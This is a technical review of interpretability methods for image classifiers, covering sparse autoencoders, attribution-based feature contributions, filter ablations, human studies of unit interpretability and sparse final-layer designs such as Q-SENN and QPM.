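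The two groups' results on adversarial images broadly agree, even though Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network and the gate acts on one layer. If the agreement extends to natural corruptions, a gated network should do worse than an ordinary one on noisy or blurred photographs. Liang and colleagues did not test this.

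## Can sparse, class-related features be extracted after training?

Researchers can look for sparse, class-related combinations of filters in a trained network without changing its weights, so its accuracy isn't affected. Such combinations might well exist because, as the previous section showed, filters that are barely selective individually can be highly selective together. Researchers still have to find the combinations and show that the network uses them.

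### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent another network's activations as a combination of a few features at a time. Most early work was on language models, but Wu also cites a 2024 study in which Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, an older convolutional classifier.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applies a simple sparse autoencoder to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that had learned to recognise 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy.

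1. The input $x$ is a list of 768 activations, one per filter, from a single position in the last 7×7 feature maps. Each photograph therefore supplies 49 lists. Sharma first subtracts the average list.
2. The encoder converts the list into the strengths of 8,192 features, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$.
3. The decoder rebuilds the list from these strengths, $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's pattern over the 768 filters, and the columns together form the dictionary.
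4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}, x) + 0.01\,\mathrm{mean}(|z|).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature. After training, the reconstruction accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the activations of the test images.

Suppose a layer has two filters and the dictionary has three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activations (1.4, 1.4) can be reconstructed exactly by adding 1.4 times each of the first two patterns, or by using 2 times the third. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the sparsity rule favours using the third pattern alone. This is also why a dictionary can usefully hold more features than the layer has filters.

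Because the total strength is an L1 norm, an autoencoder could lower it just by halving every strength and doubling the length of every pattern in the dictionary. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by fixing the length of every pattern at 1. Other autoencoders use a threshold or allow only a fixed number of active features.

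The loss does not use class labels. The dictionary includes patterns that recur often enough to reduce the reconstruction error, and many classes can share such a pattern, for example a patch of blue sky. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes features for colours and for parts of animals. One of Sharma's features responds to the cabin windows of commercial airliners. Of the 50 patches that activate it most, 39 show Boeing 737s and the rest show other aircraft.

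A feature can also match a group of classes. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied DINOv2, a transformer, which doesn't use convolutional layers to build up its features. For each feature, they found the smallest category in ImageNet's hierarchy that contained every class the feature responded to, then calculated the share of that category's classes it covered. One feature in layer 24 responded to seven species of bird out of about 59 bird classes in ImageNet, a share of 0.119. Ninety features in layer 36 each covered every class in a category of two or more classes, such as whales or warships.

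### Why a strongly active filter may hardly matter

An autoencoder trained on activations describes what the filters have detected, which the network may not use. Melander and colleagues therefore decompose the filters' contributions instead. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, a filter's contribution to a class score is its pooled activation times its weight. Earlier in the network, a filter's response passes through many other filters before reaching the score, so there is no single weight to multiply by.

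Melander and colleagues calculate contributions to the highest class score using Integrated Gradients. This method gradually turns a baseline image into the photograph and keeps track of how each change in a filter's activation affects the score. If $y$ is the score, $h_j$ is the activation of filter $j$ at one position, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph), the contribution is

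$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Adding up a filter's contributions across positions gives one number for that filter. The numbers for all the filters at one depth add up to the total change in the score.

A method that needs less computation multiplies a filter's activation by the gradient for the finished photograph, but it can miss the filter's effect entirely. Suppose the score rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so the product is too, even though the filter has raised the score by 1. Melander and colleagues approximate the integral with ten steps, which would give 0.9 in this example if the activation grew steadily.

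As the first section explained, a strongly active filter can leave a class score unchanged or even lower it, depending on its weight for the class. For a filter earlier in the network, the effect depends on how later layers process its output. For example, a filter may respond strongly to the pattern on a sofa, but after later layers process that response, it may have no effect on the "cat" score or lower it. The filter's effects at different positions may also cancel out.

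In the early layers of ResNet-50, filters that raised the score a lot at some positions also tended to lower it a lot at others. This correlation weakened with depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that early filters detect edges and textures that occur together across an image, so a filter has to both raise and lower the score to remove the overlap.

They calculated contributions for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Contributions had a higher Hoyer index than activations at every layer, and the index rose with depth, so fewer filters account for most of the effect on a class score than a list of active filters would suggest. Part of this gap may come from the baseline. A filter that is equally active on every image, including the baseline, makes the activations less sparse but contributes roughly nothing, because its activation hardly changes along the path from the baseline to the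 image. Leaving such a filter out of an explanation seems right, but subtracting the baseline's activations from each image's would make the comparison with contributions fairer.

### Which features are more class-related?

Melander and colleagues trained one set of sparse autoencoders on ResNet-50's activations and another on its contributions. The second set used only positive contributions, so it can't represent filters that lower the score. The dictionaries have three patterns per filter, or 6,144 for the 2,048 filters in the last block, and the encoder sets any strength below 0.9 to zero. On average, the reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in contributions and 84% of the variance in activations. These figures are close, so a better fit is unlikely to explain any difference in how class-related the two sets of features are.

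Melander and colleagues measure how class-related a feature is by correlating its strength with a yes/no label for the class. Features from contributions correlated more strongly with classes than features from activations did, especially in intermediate layers. They also correlated more strongly than the contributions of single filters. The paper counts the features whose correlation with some class is above 0.2, which is a fairly loose threshold on ImageNet. The validation set has 50 photographs of each class. An on/off feature would reach 0.2 if it was on for all 50 pandas and about 1,170 other photographs, or if it was on for two pandas and nothing else.

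The comparison also favours contributions because they are calculated for the score of whichever class the network ranks highest. This is the panda score for a photograph that the network recognises as a panda and the violin score for one that it recognises as a violin. Suppose two filters have an activation of 0 on the baseline and 1 on every photograph, and one affects only the panda score while the other affects only the violin score. Their activations are the same for both classes, but their contributions are (1, 0) for pandas and (0, 1) for violins. Melander and colleagues correctly stress that the autoencoder has no access to class labels, but its input depends on the network's prediction. Calculating contributions to the violin score for every photograph would remove this advantage.

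Even a feature that correlates strongly with a class may represent something else. In the seventh layer, two features closely related to violins responded to things such as hands and shiny wood, including in photographs from other classes. Such features are more useful to a person than one that simply means "violin", because they show what the network responds to.

The results depended little on how Melander and colleagues set up the autoencoder. When they combined all the features for each class, the results were nearly identical across random seeds. Larger dictionaries contained more class-related features, but the combined pattern for each class stayed much the same, so the extra features were mostly redundant. Counting class-related features is therefore a poor way to compare autoencoders with different dictionary sizes.

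### Removing the filters behind a feature

Melander and colleagues tested whether the features affect the network's classifications. They took the feature most correlated with a class, removed the filters with the highest weights in its pattern, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random. For the black widow spider, they used the two most correlated features. Removing 2% of the filters greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. In ResNet-50, 2% is about 5 filters in the narrowest blocks and 41 in the widest.

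Across the classes, it took fewer removals to disable a class when filters were chosen by their contributions rather than their activations. Removing filters became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks. The approach also worked for the broader category of dogs. Removing the filters behind the dog-related features in any of several late blocks left the network unable to classify dogs but had little effect on other images.

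This test is stronger evidence than the correlations, but a randomly chosen ImageNet class usually has little in common with black widows. Measuring accuracy on ImageNet's other spider classes would show whether the removed filters were specific to black widows or to spiders in general.

In the reverse test, Melander and colleagues removed every filter except the chosen ones. The network could then classify the target class accurately and almost nothing else. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that labelled every photograph "black widow" would get the same result. They do not report how often the remaining filters produced that label for other classes.

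The removals are also relevant to Liang and colleagues' ordinary network, which still recognised aeroplanes without the filters most active on them. Choosing filters by contribution rather than activity might have found a group that the network needed to recognise aeroplanes.

Melander and colleagues repeated the analysis on ViT-B, a transformer. Features from activations correlated more strongly with classes than features from contributions did, the opposite of the ResNet-50 result. But removing the units identified using features from contributions still did damage that was more specific to the target class. In one type of layer in the deeper half of the network, removing the units behind a class's activation features hurt other classes more than the class itself. So the features that correlate most strongly with a class aren't always the ones that support its classification. The experiment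 was small, with six trials per layer, each covering ten target classes and ten images per class, and it used autoencoder settings chosen for ResNet-50.

### Other tests on convolutional networks

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the pooled activations of a ResNet-18 for Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Flovik then computed each feature's mean strength on each class, the same measure the class-filter table uses for filters. Each class had one dominant feature. Suppressing the dominant feature for churches cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes.

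Finding one feature for each of only ten classes is unsurprising, because these features come from the layer just before the class scores, where combinations of filters have to separate the classes. Flovik found more sharing of features between classes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Some features were shared on Imagenette too, such as one for towers that responded to churches and to tall, old-fashioned petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise churches by their steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chainsaws improved slightly, which suggests that the network had treated towers as evidence against chainsaws.

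Sharma got a very different result from suppressing features. Three of the eight features in the experiment looked perfectly class-specific, because the 50 patches that activated each one most all came from one family of aircraft. These patches aren't 50 independent cases, since one photograph can supply several patches and the test set averages only about 14 photographs per family. Suppressing any one of the eight features across the whole image changed no predictions, and the score of the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average.

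The sizes of the interventions probably explain much of the difference. Sharma sets the strength of one feature to zero and rebuilds the activations from the others, which removes only that feature's share. Flovik multiplies each weight from filter $j$ in the final layer by

$$\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|),$$

where $c_j$ is the filter's entry in the feature's pattern and $\alpha$ is a strength that the researcher chooses. If $\alpha$ is 4, a filter with an entry of 0.25 or more loses all its influence, and one with an entry of 0.1 keeps 60% of it. The edit therefore also removes whatever those filters contribute through other features. It resembles removing a group of filters more than removing a feature.

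Sharma rebuilt the activations without suppressing anything to measure the damage the autoencoder does by itself, and the reported drops exclude that damage. Suppressing a random feature had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most of the 8,192 features may well be inactive on a given image. Blurring the area of the photograph around the patch that most activated a feature was more informative. It changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size. The features pointed to parts of the image that affected predictions, but the network had enough other evidence to do without any one of them. Sharma chose the eight features by hand for their clear meanings, so they may not be typical.

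Park and colleagues applied the method to microscope images of neurons grown from patients' cells. They trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 images to distinguish healthy neurons from neurons with one of three mutations linked to Parkinson's disease. A linear classifier using the network's own activations was 90.3% accurate. The table shows the effect of replacing 512 filters with a dictionary of 4,096 features and increasing the penalty on active features.

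| Sparsity penalty | Average number of active features | Variance left unexplained | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.5% or 89.9% |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

The paper lists the middle setting twice, with two accuracies, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Even at the highest penalty, accuracy was only about two points lower than with the original filters, so the features retain most of the information needed to tell the classes apart. But at that penalty, which Park and colleagues use to interpret the features, the reconstruction misses almost three quarters of the variance in the activations.

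Park and colleagues report that the autoencoder had significantly more class-specific feature maps than the original network. They count a map as specific to a mutation if its activation differs between healthy and mutated neurons by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. This is a low threshold, equivalent to a class selectivity index of 0.2 for two classes. The autoencoder also had 3,866 active feature maps, compared with 512 in the original network. If the comparison uses raw numbers, as the wording suggests, the autoencoder would have about 7.5 times as many class-specific maps even if the proportion were the same. The original network was also trained on class labels, so it probably already contained features related to the mutations before the autoencoder was applied.

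A stricter control is an autoencoder with random weights, which shows how meaningful features can look when the autoencoder has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the images that activated trained and random features in CLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions. In two of the four layers examined, some trained features had clearer meanings than random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous, so the difference was not always clear.

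The most activating images can also leave a feature's meaning unclear when two properties usually occur together, such as the colour and texture of a bird's plumage. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured this for two transformers in *From Activation to Intervention* by asking a language model which of two new photographs would activate a feature more, a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one transformer and a set of bird photographs, the language model was right 62.8% of the time when given a written description of the feature, 66.3% when given the most activating images, and 73.0% when also given images that barely activated the feature.

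## Do people understand sparse, class-specific filters better?

The last premise of the argument for sparse, class-related activations is that people understand such filters better. One way to test this is to show people what a filter responds to and ask them to predict its response to new images.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this kind of test on nine networks, including GoogLeNet, several ResNets and two transformers. A participant sees two sets of nine photographs, one on each side of the screen. One set activates a unit very strongly, and the other comes from the opposite extreme. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant tries to pick the one that activates the unit more.

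The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They gave over 130,000 responses for 767 units, and Zimmermann and colleagues kept the 76,000 that passed quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit, and the unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers. The average score was about 80% for every network, compared with 50% for guessing.

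Individual units differed much more than the network averages did. Units that rarely fire might respond to one particular feature that people can easily spot, so Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether sparser units had higher scores. They measured sparseness in two ways on the ImageNet validation images:

- the share of positions in a unit's feature map with no positive activation, averaged over the images
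- the share of images for which the whole feature map has no positive activation

Neither measure had a meaningful relation to the interpretability scores. Noise could have hidden a weak relation, so sparsity may still help slightly, but it probably didn't hide a strong one. With 30 answers per unit, a unit that people judge correctly 80% of the time will score between 73% and 87% about two times in three. With 84 units per network, a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to be statistically significant in a single network.

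The 80% average also overstates how well people understood the units, because participants learned something about the images at the extremes but little about the units' general behaviour. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs in the centre, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. When the reference images were synthetic images generated to activate the unit, scores fell almost to chance.

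None of these units came from a network trained to be sparse or class-specific. Both measures describe the sparsity of each filter without using class labels, so the results don't show whether class-specific units are easier to understand. The harder version of the test also wouldn't suit class-specific units. A filter that responds to only one ImageNet class is active on about 0.1% of the images, so a photograph at the 99th percentile would come from another class and produce no response.

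### Measures that stand in for people

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers therefore often rely on properties they can calculate and assume that these correlate with human understanding.

One such property is localisation, which Liang and colleagues measured. A localised filter responds in one place rather than all over the image. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a similar property, the local contrast in each unit's feature maps, was related to how well people understood the unit. Its correlations with the human scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, so units with concentrated responses weren't noticeably easier to understand.

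*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure that also considers what is at the location. It compares each filter's feature maps with images in which people have marked objects, colours and other visual concepts. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its filters match. The paper's training method divides each layer's filters into groups and encourages the filters in a group to respond to the same region of an image. It doesn't use class labels for this.

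They tested the method on artificial images of squares, circles and triangles in red, blue and green. These images contain 15 concepts: three shapes, three colours and their nine combinations. When the network had to learn only whether an image contained a square, ordinary training produced filters for 10 of the 15 concepts, and training with groups produced filters for 14. When the labels specified every shape and colour, the network learned the concepts very well with either kind of training.

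This measure rewards variety, which class-specific training doesn't aim for. If 300 filters all matched "cat", the layer would get only one point. People's only role in the measure is to mark the images. Nobody checks whether a person can work out a filter's concept from its responses.

A vision-language model can take the person's place more directly. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, along with maps of where the neuron responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all the responses. The neurons came from transformers of different sizes. Some were "Rosetta neurons", whose activation patterns resembled those of a neuron in another, independently trained network. In larger networks, GPT-5.4 found a single feature for a higher proportion of the Rosetta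 neurons and a lower proportion of the others.

Dravid and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5.4, by giving it ten new images per neuron, five that activated the neuron strongly and five from the bottom half of its activations. It sorted 79% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. This check compares the judge with the neurons' activations, not with people's opinions. It also uses images from near the extremes of activation, and in Zimmermann and colleagues' test people did well on such images but failed on less extreme ones. Finally, it tests the model's predictions, whereas the results about network size depend on its yes-or-no verdicts.

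Those verdicts also depend on the procedure. GPT-5.4 approved fewer neurons when shown more images of each, although the gap between Rosetta neurons and the others stayed about the same. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if it is species, so they use the verdicts to compare groups of neurons, which seems reasonable. Such a judge would probably approve a class-specific filter, because "panda" correctly describes 20 photographs of pandas.

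### Short explanations and correct ones

Padalkar and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of conditions in their rules. Panousis and Marcos (2026) report in *Clarity* that a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people prefer explanations with only a handful of concepts. But the length of an explanation shows only how much a person has to read, not whether the items listed are true of the image.

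Panousis and Marcos separate these properties in concept bottleneck models. Such a model first gives an image a score for each of a set of named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the class from those scores. They measure three things:

- sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image
- precision, the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked as present
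- accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly

Precision here has nothing to do with a filter's top images, unlike the measure of the same name in the third section. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{sparsity}} + \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{accuracy}}}.$$

A harmonic mean is low if any one of its components is low, so a model can't make up for false concepts by using few of them.

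The next table shows three of their models for photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 possible concepts. Two take their concept scores from CLIP without training on the concepts. The third was trained on the annotations to predict the concepts. The number of active concepts follows from the sparsity.

| Source of the concept scores | Active concepts per image | Sparsity | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
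|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, sparser version | 8 | 0.974 | 0.175 | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| CLIP, less sparse version | 51 | 0.837 | 0.153 | 83.2% | 0.33 |
| Trained on annotations | 11 | 0.966 | 0.538 | 77.5% | 0.72 |

The first and third models give explanations of similar length, but roughly one or two of the first model's eight concepts are correct, compared with about six of the third model's 11. The first model still classifies more than two thirds of the birds correctly. It can do this because a concept's score may help separate two species even when its name is wrong. A "red bill" score is useful to the model if it is high for one species and low for another, whatever colour their bills are.

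Panousis and Marcos showed each of 50 participants the active concepts for 30 images and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Answers ranged from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score is the average of its answers. Trust had a correlation of 0.94 with precision and 0.97 with Clarity. Its correlation with sparsity was 0.63, which was not statistically significant.

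Judging by the reported p-values, these correlations cover only eight models. With so few, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with anything from no relation to a very strong one, so the study doesn't show that sparsity is unimportant. Its evidence that correct concepts matter is stronger.

The trust score records how strongly participants believed that a model was right, which is also different from how well they understood the model. People who understood a model well would have trusted it when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. Trust tended to be lower for more accurate models, although this correlation wasn't significant either.

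### A filter that repeats the label

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a dog, and the explanation is that its dog filter was active. This explanation is short and correct, since the filter did determine the answer, but it leaves out what in the photograph made the network choose "dog", which is what a person would want to know. Answering that requires explaining why the filter responded, and the layers that turned the pixels into that response are as hard to understand as before.

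*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to PIP-Net, an earlier network with sparse connections between its features and classes. Many of PIP-Net's features connect to only one class or a few and end up detecting the class itself, so its classes are, in the paper's words, "represented with themselves".

The objection gets stronger as the filters become more class-specific. A filter that detected dogs perfectly would still add nothing to the answer "dog". Every classifier already has a unit like this for each class in its output layer, and nobody considers those units enough to make a network interpretable. Training for class-specific filters could just reproduce the output one layer earlier.

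Human tests don't necessarily show whether people understand which feature a filter responds to. In the task used by Zimmermann and colleagues, a participant could get a perfect score by matching a panda with nine other pandas, without learning whether the filter responds to the black eye patches, the white fur or the bamboo.

Even so, class-specific filters can provide more than the label, because their feature maps can locate the evidence, as with Padalkar and colleagues' bathroom filter. Class activation maps also do this in ordinary networks, so class-specific filters add something only if they separate evidence that a class activation map combines, such as toilets and sinks.

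Filters can also show which classes the network treats as similar. For example, a filter that cars and trucks share may respond to wheels. However, this information comes from filters that are not specific to one class, so it supports sharing features between classes more than separating them by class.

Errors may also be easier to trace. If the network classifies a truck as a car, a researcher can find the car filter that responded most, see where it responded and check whether removing it corrects the answer. If that filter responds to a particular shape of windscreen, the researcher has found a cause, but if it responds to cars in general, the researcher has learned only that the network misclassified the truck.

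### Sharing a few features across classes

Another way to get short explanations is to let only a few features count towards each class, while allowing classes to share features. This makes the final layer's weights sparse, but not necessarily the activations. An image may activate many features, but only a few affect any given class score.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, leave a trained network's filters unchanged and replace only the final layer. They fit its weights $\beta$ with a penalty called the elastic net,

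$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right].$$

The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ produces a sparser layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the number of features per class falls from 2,048 to between 20 and 30. The table shows the network's accuracy when it uses all its features, only the ten with the largest weights, or all except those ten.

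| Final layer | All features | Only the top 10 | Without the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

A list of the top ten features covers most of what the sparse layer uses. The same kind of list would be misleading for the ordinary layer, because its other features can do nearly as well as the top ten.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the network's behaviour. They showed participants pictures of five features that the final layer used for a class, with their weights, but didn't name the class. Participants chose which of three photographs fitted best, and an answer was correct if the network gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and participants were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the ordinary one.

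Five features make up a much larger part of the sparse layer's decision, so participants had more of the relevant information. A sparse layer should provide this advantage. The test measures prediction, which is closer to understanding than trust is. The filters were the same in both conditions, so people's predictions improved without any filter becoming more class-specific.

The sparse layer also made errors easier to trace. Setting a single feature to zero corrected the network's prediction for over 30% of the ImageNet images it had misclassified. Wong and colleagues showed people some of these images without the true or predicted class. People found the top feature for the predicted class in 71% of the images, compared with 17% for a random feature. Other features exposed unwanted shortcuts. For example, adding a chain-link fence to photographs could make the network classify them as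 baseball players, which a filter that responded to all baseball players wouldn't have revealed.

Twenty features are still a lot to consider at once. But *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) reports that limiting the method to five per class lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 58.0%. Q-SENN instead alternates several times between choosing connections and retraining the filters, so that the features adapt to the chosen connections. It uses 50 features in total and an average of five per class, and each connection has one of three values: positive, negative or zero. Its accuracy on ImageNet is 74.3%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

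Classes have to share features because the total number of features is small. With 200 bird species and five features each, there are 1,000 connections, so each of the 50 features is used by 20 species on average. With 731 features, the number PIP-Net used on the same birds, the average would be 1.4. Fifty features are still plenty to tell the species apart, because there are over two million ways to choose five of them.

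Sharing features between classes may also discourage reliance on backgrounds. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds whose backgrounds matched their species during training but not at test time. The ordinary network was 39.4% accurate and Q-SENN was 67.3% accurate. They suggest that a feature has to respond to something useful for several classes, which makes a background tied to one species less useful.

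QPM, introduced in 2025, gives every class exactly five features with equal weights. It chooses the features and connections together by maximising

$$\sum_{c,d} A_{cd}W_{cd}s_d - s^\top R s + b^\top s.$$

$s_d$ is 1 if the network keeps feature $d$, and $W_{cd}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. $A_{cd}$ is the correlation between the feature and the class label, so the first term favours connecting classes to features that correlate with them. The second term discourages keeping features that respond to similar classes, and the third favours features that respond in a small region. No two classes may have the same five features. After this step, the connections stay fixed while the filters train further. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the design to a visual foundation model, a large network trained for general use.

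Sharing features between classes resembles the filter-class entanglement that Liang and colleagues set out to reduce, but Norrenbrock and colleagues do it deliberately. Unlike an ordinary network, theirs gives each class only five features, all with the same weight. That makes the connections easy to read, but the features also need to be understandable. A feature assigned to 20 bird species might detect a red crown that they all have. Or it might detect each species separately, in which case the only accurate description would be a list of their names. The correlations in $A$ make a common property more likely but don't guarantee one.

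### Rottweiler or Doberman?

Norrenbrock and colleagues illustrate QPM with two dog breeds that look alike except for their heads. In this invented version with numbers, the breeds share four of their five features. The activations are for a photograph of a Rottweiler.

| Feature | Activation | Used for Rottweiler | Used for Doberman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-tan coat | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Short fur | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
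| Hanging ears | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Deep chest | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Broad head | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| Narrow head | 0.3 | No | Yes |

Each class score is the sum of five activations, which gives 4.6 for Rottweiler and 3.8 for Doberman. The four shared features add 3.5 to both scores, so the whole difference comes from the head. The explanation shows why the network chose Rottweiler over Doberman.

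Suppose instead that each breed has five filters of its own. On the same photograph, the Rottweiler filters might have a total activation of 4.6 and the Doberman filters 0.5. The gap is much larger, and a list of active filters is easy to interpret, but a person can learn from it only that the photograph looks like a Rottweiler. To find out why, they have to examine the feature maps. The maps may show the reason if one filter responds only to the head and another only to the coat, but not if all five respond to the whole dog.

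Now suppose another Rottweiler has turned its head, and both networks mistake it for a Doberman. In the first network, the activation for "broad head" falls to 0.4 and the activation for "narrow head" rises to 1.0. The Rottweiler score becomes 3.9 and the Doberman score 4.5, and the mistake clearly comes from the head. In the second network, the Doberman filters are more active than the Rottweiler filters. This shows which filters to investigate, but not what in the image caused the mistake.

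The comparison favours shared features partly because the table gives them clear names. A real network has only numbered features, and a person has to work out the names from images. If the feature named "broad head" responded instead to heavy dogs, or to collars common on Rottweilers in the training photographs, the first explanation would be more specific than the second but wrong.
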